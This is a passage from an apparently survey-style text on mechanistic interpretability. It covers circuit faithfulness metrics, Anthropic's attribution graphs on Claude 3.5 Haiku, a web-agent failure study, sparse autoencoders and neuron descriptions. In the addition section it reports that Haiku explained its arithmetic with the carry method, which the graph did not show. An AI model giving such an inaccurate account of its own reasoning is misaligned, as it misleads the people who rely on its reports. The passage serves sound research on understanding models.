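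Such programs need a score to tell them whether a circuit is good. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the usual scores depend heavily on choices that look like technicalities. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored Wang's circuit in several ways:

- Cutting the connections outside the circuit, instead of replacing whole heads, gave much higher scores. With the word positions that Wang's team had specified, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.
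- Using activations from a single altered prompt instead of an average lowered the scores.
- Sentences that mention John before Mary scored higher than those that mention Mary first.

The order of the arithmetic also changes the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the whole model scores the right name higher by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging the points before dividing gives 2/2.25, or about 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%.

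Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the circuit's task. Setting the components outside the circuit to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must supply that too. Replacing them with averages preserves this information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is correct. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, where one connection carries only token positions. Because these are the same for every input, the connection belongs to the circuit under zeroing but not under replacement with values from another input. An earlier comparison had tested ACDC and two other search methods against a reference circuit defined by zeroing, although the methods used replacement. When the reference circuit was also defined by replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

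Researchers can therefore fix part of the problem by stating their procedure and exact task, but this doesn't help with the variation between prompts. Under Wang's procedure, scores on individual prompts ranged widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% can come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

### Attribution graphs

Another weakness of circuits made of attention heads is that a single head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses much finer units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

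The units come from a *transcoder*, a second network trained to predict what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it. Only a few entries from a long learned list may be active at once. A sparse autoencoder also has such a list, but it rewrites the activations at one place, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each entry reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output there and at every later layer:

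$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the entries that read from layer $\ell$, JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output. Ameisen and colleagues call the entries features, though they too are only candidate features. The version for Haiku has 30 million of them, about 235 of which are active on a typical token.

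Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

A 50% match is too poor to explain a particular output, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as extra terms and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence for the explanation because the correction guarantees it.

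With the attention patterns fixed, along with a rescaling step, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two. Adding up everything that flows into a feature gives its strength before the threshold. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

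Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program ranks the nodes by their total direct and indirect influence on the output and removes the weakest. The standard setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. The remaining graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so a researcher reads the features, labels them and groups similar ones by hand.

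For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph goes from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

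#### Planning a rhyme

The language model Haiku writes one word at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line and also helped to produce the earlier word "like", which leads towards a comparison with an animal.

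Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line suited to "habit" instead. Interventions changed the planned word only when made at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding features for a chosen word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it, though how often is less clear. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

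#### Mental addition

When Haiku is asked for 36 + 59, it works along parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, through a feature that detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

The model can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so it first needs features for particular digit pairs. A feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so its total for 1+4 plus its total for 2+3 must equal its total for 1+3 plus its total for 2+4. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which makes 5.

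When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. This explanation isn't exact, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

The digit-pair feature also turned up in text that contains no sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model predict it. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

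When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. The graph showed no such procedure, so the model's explanation was a poor guide to its computation on this task. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied how models represent numbers, describe addition as closer to the dial method found in small networks. Ameisen and colleagues think this largely agrees with their own account, but more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour, and some of their features don't fit the dial method.

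### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest omission is attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it misses the match on "Aunt", which the older work on induction heads had explained. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially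 useless" in many such cases.

In other cases, the error terms dominate. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to the request. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being switched off. For example, features for a famous name suppress other features that would lead Haiku to say it can't answer.

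The replacement model may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains of steps. Each graph is best treated as a hypothesis and tested by intervening on the original model.

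Other groups have rebuilt the method. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire tested it on a mechanism that researchers had already studied. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders to the way GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The resulting graph can be compared with earlier findings, which nobody can do for most of what Haiku does. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the replications by Goodfire and others reproduced many of the original findings. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of Anthropic's code, but a replication that uses the same kind of transcoder has the same limitations, including the missing attention patterns.

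### A web agent that invents buttons

Almost all of these studies explain how a model produces one word after a short prompt. By 2026 companies were using models as agents that take many steps and react to what they find. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard tools on such an agent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, carried out tasks on live websites and received a list of the available actions at every step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Often the model tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

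The researchers first looked for components responsible for the error, but no single component accounted for it. Of the many combinations of changes they tried, the best strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three MLP layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

Activation patching had a more basic problem. It needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, but the valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. The team tried to make matched pairs by deleting the model's chosen valid action, but this produced an invented action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after one step. The relevant part of the input also varied. When the model had used the same page element before, scrambling the action list often made no difference, because the model could take the element from its own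 history.

Simpler tools did better. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect a coming error before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering the model by shifting its activations along the direction found by a similar probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the text format of the action list, so the direction partly reflected the format.

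Aghzal and colleagues could thus predict the error and often prevent it, but they couldn't explain it. They studied one fairly small model and one kind of mistake, and they didn't train a transcoder or sparse autoencoder on agent data, so a better-suited method might find more. They mention other 2026 work that traces longer responses or looks for places to intervene on distributed behaviour, but say there are still few methods for failures spread over many steps.

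### How much has anyone traced?

In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher leaving the field in 2024 complained that indirect object identification "remains the most interesting circuit we've found in any language model". The researcher argued that if the methods worked well, people would already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters.

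The complaint was fair when it appeared, but the first part is now out of date. Choosing a rhyme in advance is a more interesting behaviour than picking between two names, and Haiku is a far more capable model than GPT-2 small. But the 2022 circuit is still among the most thoroughly examined. It covers a family of sentences, and other teams have spent years looking for flaws in it, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt and has had no comparable test for missing parts. The web-agent study suggests that the second part still holds, since it found no clear circuit in a model of just that size.

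Researchers also keep returning to the 2022 circuit because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task in GPT-2 small, partly because the answer is a single word and there are earlier findings to compare with. But the circuit is becoming less useful as a test because it is so well known, and an AI system that appears to rediscover it may just be remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit by citing published work and tutorials, and wrongly credits it to Anthropic.

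Nobody has measured what share of a language model's behaviour researchers have traced. The closest figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gained some insight into Haiku on a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, judged success by their own satisfaction, and explained only part of what happened on each one, so the figure doesn't show how much of Haiku's behaviour they understand. A sound estimate would need a random sample of ordinary use and an agreed standard for when an output counts as explained. The traced share is probably very small, because the detailed studies cover a few dozen behaviours at most, nearly all on short prompts, and people use these models for an enormous range of tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

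## Splitting a whole model into features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents at one place inside it. They don't need to choose a behaviour first, as they do in circuit studies, which look for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Sparse autoencoders dominated the field in 2024, and the transcoders used to build attribution graphs are a related method.

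Researchers wanted to split networks into better parts than those the architecture provides. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They consider neurons, attention heads and layers a poor choice of parts, partly because some representations seem to span several layers.

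One alternative is to train a model without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that researchers at Anthropic tried this, but neurons kept several meanings even when only one neuron could be active at a time. The paper explains this with an example in which four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each calls for a different next word, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron detects only A, the model is right whenever A occurs and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. The team instead left the model as it was and trained a second network to separate the meanings.

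### How the method works

The second network turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list. The first half, the encoder, computes the strength of each entry $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, adds up one direction $d_i$ per entry, each of length 1, in proportion to these strengths:

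$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over billions of activations to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. The entries are only candidate features, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls them *latents*.

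Suppose a model has two neurons, with activations of 2.6 and 1.8, and an autoencoder has learned four latents. Each latent's encoder weight vector equals the latent's direction, and all the offsets are zero.

| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 3 |
| Question | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3 | 0 |
| Date | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

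The decoder computes 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8), which is the original vector. Neither neuron's value means much alone, but the two active latents together indicate a question in French.

The example also shows a flaw in the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Lowering both strengths by 0.2 adds an error of 0.08 but reduces the penalty by 0.16, so the loss falls to 1.52. The autoencoder therefore learns to understate every strength, a problem called *shrinkage*.

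### The runs of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, because anything its MLP layer computes affects the output almost directly. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the model's activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The latents were much more specific. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

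At the time it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

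OpenAI then applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They kept a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. They acknowledged that their 64-token passages may be too short to bring out the most interesting behaviour.

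Each of these runs covered a single place in a model, and outsiders had no access to the weights of Sonnet or GPT-4. Google DeepMind addressed both problems with Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. It covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and at a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents, though many of the latents probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, which few outsiders could have paid for.

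### Labelling latents and changing them

An autoencoder doesn't label the directions it finds, so Bricken and colleagues had Claude read passages on which a latent was active and write an explanation. Claude then used only the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on new text, and its predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons. Claude also predicted which words a latent made more likely, and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. One of the researchers rated how interpretable a sample of latents and neurons was, without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

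The labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. Only 25% of the tokens that weakly activated the Arabic latent were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that strongly activated it. A label written from the strongest examples can therefore be wrong about much of what a latent does.

A label that is too broad can also get a high automated score. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" scored well because it covered those cases, even though it wrongly predicted that the unit would fire on every other "stop". Checking for such false positives with a large language model was too expensive for Gao and colleagues to do at scale.

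A more serious problem is that a high automated score for a latent's label is weak evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the latents simply detected one word, and the team could make little sense of the others, so training had evidently added something. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores do not capture this difference. One possible reason is that a latent for a single word is very easy to describe.

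Interventions give better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how later layers use them. Templeton and colleagues set chosen latents to unusual values while Sonnet was running. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A latent for errors in code fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising it made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

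Another latent fired on functions that add two numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. With this latent raised, Sonnet gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

The researchers also found latents for deception, scam emails and biological weapons, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. A model trained on text about lying needs some way to represent lying, whether or not the model itself lies.

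### What the reconstructions leave out

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

On a more common scale, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. That scale compares the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues had used a similar scale for their one-layer model, where the main list recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction and the largest recovered 94.5%. Neither figure measures how much of the layer anyone understood.

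The 10% figure is more useful, and more worrying for safety work. A model trained with a tenth of the computation can still write fluently, so the reconstruction may mostly lose the subtler abilities that distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Researchers who look only at the latents could miss the abilities they are worried about.

Many concepts are also missing from the lists. Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest list. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text, so common chemical elements nearly always had one and rare elements usually didn't. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a list with about a billion working latents. The model may still represent such a concept by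 combining broader ones. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City.

Templeton and colleagues thought the number of features they had found was probably orders of magnitude too small, even for the one layer they studied. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Sonnet did. Adding more latents may not be enough either. In their fits, Gao and colleagues found that some error remains no matter how many latents the autoencoder has, if the number active at once stays the same. They suggest that part of the activations may be noise or have some structure other than a sparse sum.

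### Dead, split and absorbed latents

Researchers call a latent *dead* if it stays inactive over a large sample, such as 10 million tokens. In the Sonnet runs, about 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest list, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million in use. Dead latents are mostly an engineering problem. In some of Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, the share reached 90%, but they reduced it to 7% in their GPT-4 run. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that made dead latents help explain the remaining error.

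*Feature splitting* is harder to fix. When researchers train a longer list, one latent is often replaced by several narrower ones. The smallest Sonnet list had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The one-layer model's list had a latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. When the list grew from 512 latents to 4,096, that latent split into three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third, which puzzled the researchers at first, fired on strings that decode into readable text.

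Splitting can reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to look for. It also makes the number of latents for a concept depend partly on the length of the list, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a model has some ideal set of features and that shorter lists summarise it. If so, the choice of length matters less, but nobody has found a length at which splitting stops.

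*Feature absorption* makes latents unreliable as detectors. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" because a latent for the word "short" already includes that feature. The penalty encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Using a separate latent for each requires a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing between the two directions rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the "short" latent includes "starts with S" and the general latent stays off.

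The general latent would be accurate on most words and wrong on a few, and someone relying on it wouldn't know which. The same could happen with a latent for deception if some common kind of deception had its own latent. Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the concept and looking for inputs where the probe fires but the latent doesn't. This works only for concepts they have already thought of, and Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe may be more reliable for those anyway.

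### Lists that change from run to run

Barez and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half the latents stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder and change only the random starting point. This counts against the idea that latents are the model's own units, because retraining should find the same units again. Common, clear latents tend to reappear, while rare or highly specific ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related latents are more stable than their individual members.

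Bricken and colleagues had earlier found more agreement, even between two separately trained one-layer models. They matched each latent in one model to the latent in the other with the most similar activity, and the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two results are compatible, since half the latents had a match weaker than 0.72. The one-layer study was also an easier test of the method, because a small model probably has fewer rare features on which the two sets of latents could differ.

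The example above helps explain the instability. The vector (2.6, 1.8) is 3 parts "French text" plus 1 part "question", but it is also 2.6 parts of the first neuron plus 1.8 parts of the second. Both descriptions use two directions, so we can't tell from a single vector which is right. We need the pattern across many inputs, and mathematicians have shown that this pattern identifies the true directions when they are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that directions in language models are too closely related to meet this condition, so several different lists of directions can fit the same activations.

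### Better autoencoders

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many variants, which mostly differ in how they limit the number of active latents. In 2025, Bussmann and others introduced *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls.

| Variant | How it works | Failure it reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the rest to zero | Shrinkage | Uses the same number of latents for simple and complex tokens |
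| Batch TopK | Shares one budget of active latents across many tokens | Shrinkage, and TopK's fixed number per token | Needs a separate threshold when in use |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents, not their strength | Shrinkage | Needs the most tuning |
| Matryoshka | Makes the first part of the list rebuild the activation without the rest | Absorption | Slightly worse reconstruction |

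In the first three variants, an active latent can reach its full strength, but the incentive for absorption remains because using one latent instead of two still helps. Matryoshka training addresses this incentive. The first part of the list is too small to include a latent as specific as "short", so the "starts with S" latent has to activate on that word.

Most comparisons between autoencoder variants measure how accurately each one rebuilds activations with a given number of latents. Barez and colleagues caution that improving this accuracy doesn't reliably make an autoencoder more useful. They also point out that few comparisons account for the differences between autoencoders trained from different random starting points, which can be larger than the differences between variants.

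Open collections of sparse autoencoders have kept growing. *Llama Scope* (2024) applied TopK autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes both autoencoders and transcoders, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Miller and others that fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the autoencoder's directions perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in terms of those directions, and researchers can recover the directions reliably. But the result applies to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't settle which features the original model used.

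### Decomposing the weights instead

Another group of researchers doubts that activations are the right thing to decompose. Activations reflect the text as well as the model, so an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the text that the model does nothing with. In early 2025 Braun, Bushnaq and others, mostly at Apollo Research, proposed splitting the parameters instead. Their method writes the network's weights $W$ as a sum of components of the same shape:

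$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

The method trains components to add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. A component can span several layers, so researchers don't have to assume that each feature belongs to one layer.

A later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tests directly whether a component matters by estimating which components an input doesn't need, turning those down by random amounts and checking that the output stays the same. Each component is a part of the network's weights that the network uses on some inputs and not on others, whereas a latent is a pattern in its activations. The components add up to the full weights, so they leave no unexplained remainder in the weights comparable to an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

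The 2025 experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including the small superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. The method needs to succeed on such networks, but autoencoders also looked good on small networks before their problems became clear. A person must still work out what each component does, and requiring that few components be active could create a new version of splitting or absorption.

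### Are latents the model's own units?

By the end of 2024, these runs had shown that production models contain many directions that match recognisable concepts, and that changing some of them alters the models' behaviour as expected. Researchers had no other comparable method for finding such directions in bulk without choosing the concepts first. Individual neurons don't account for these directions, because 82% of the Sonnet latents sampled had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers.

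Some latents also affect the model's output at their ordinary strengths, which is better evidence than forcing one to ten times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a passage in which John says he wants to be alone and the next word describes how he feels. They switched off each active latent in turn and found that the two that contributed most to the prediction of "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

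But a direction can affect behaviour without being a basic unit of the model. Pushing along "San Francisco" would probably change the output whether the model has one feature for the city, eleven, or a continuous range that the autoencoder divides into pieces. The number and boundaries of latents depend on the length of the list, the penalty and the random starting point, which are properties of the autoencoder and its training rather than of the model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a list of latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. Current evidence supports this for the list as a whole, although the common latents that reappear across runs are more likely to be features of the model itself.

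## Can a model's own neurons be read directly?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed a network's own neurons were too muddled to interpret. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, researchers can study a model without a second network, which avoids reconstruction errors and lists of features that change from one training run to the next.

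### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The team interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in neurons that mainly detected dogs so that later layers could recover it.

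Much of the evidence on language models came from an attempt to automate the reading of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the explanation alone. They scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

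GPT-4's explanations of the neurons scored about 0.15 on average. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that human explanations were better than GPT-4's and that the method worked poorly on larger models.

A neuron can score low because it is hard to explain or because the explanation is poor. Stronger models wrote better explanations, so poor explanations caused some of the low scores. The team also searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that these directions averaged 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. This suggested that neurons were the wrong thing to study, although the search had selected directions for being easy to explain, whether or not the model used them.

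Even the high scores were doubtful. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each explanation as a claim that a neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. The most confident explanations had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the model used them to handle those concepts.

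### Better descriptions and circuits made of neurons

Some researchers kept working on neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists several of their findings, including neurons that detect particular words or phrases and neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is.

Many newer models also have a different kind of neuron, which multiplies two readings of the residual stream $z$:

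$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron adds $a$ times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Because $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, researchers interpret the two signs, or *poles*, separately. For example, in one neuron of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, $a$ is most negative on places in the American Pacific Northwest and most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

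That example comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce. They described both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model trained for the purpose wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each pole, and a second model picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on other text. On a random sample of 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. Each neuron cost about 5 cents to describe.

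The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 exaggerates the progress, because the two studies used different models and texts, and Choi and colleagues had trained their scoring model on similar descriptions. With an ordinary language model as the scorer, the average fell to 0.38. The descriptions also mainly cover a neuron's strongest activations. Some neurons labeled "bible" fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

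In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Transluce, then asked whether neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", not "is") when the rest of the MLP layers was held at its average. Without those neurons, the model largely lost this ability.

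They also repeated the Dallas example from the attribution graphs. On a similar prompt, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's answer as expected. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a readable function, but the six groups include only 23 of the 257 influential neurons.

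Some of the units that transcoders learn are effectively the model's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 open transcoders for units whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These units typically account for about half of all activity or more in late layers, but they are much rarer in early layers.

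Neurons are also relevant to why lists of latents change between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 latents twice, 9,800 latents reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, but only 10,500 of those matched neurons. Neurons therefore explain much of the stable part of these lists, but less than half of it in the longest lists.

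Transcoders did much better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best-matching transcoder entry and the best-matching neuron. The entry activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Superposition would produce this result if the model represents the phrases across several neurons. But a transcoder may also learn patterns the model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only a layer's strongest neurons and adding a small learned correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately.

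### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

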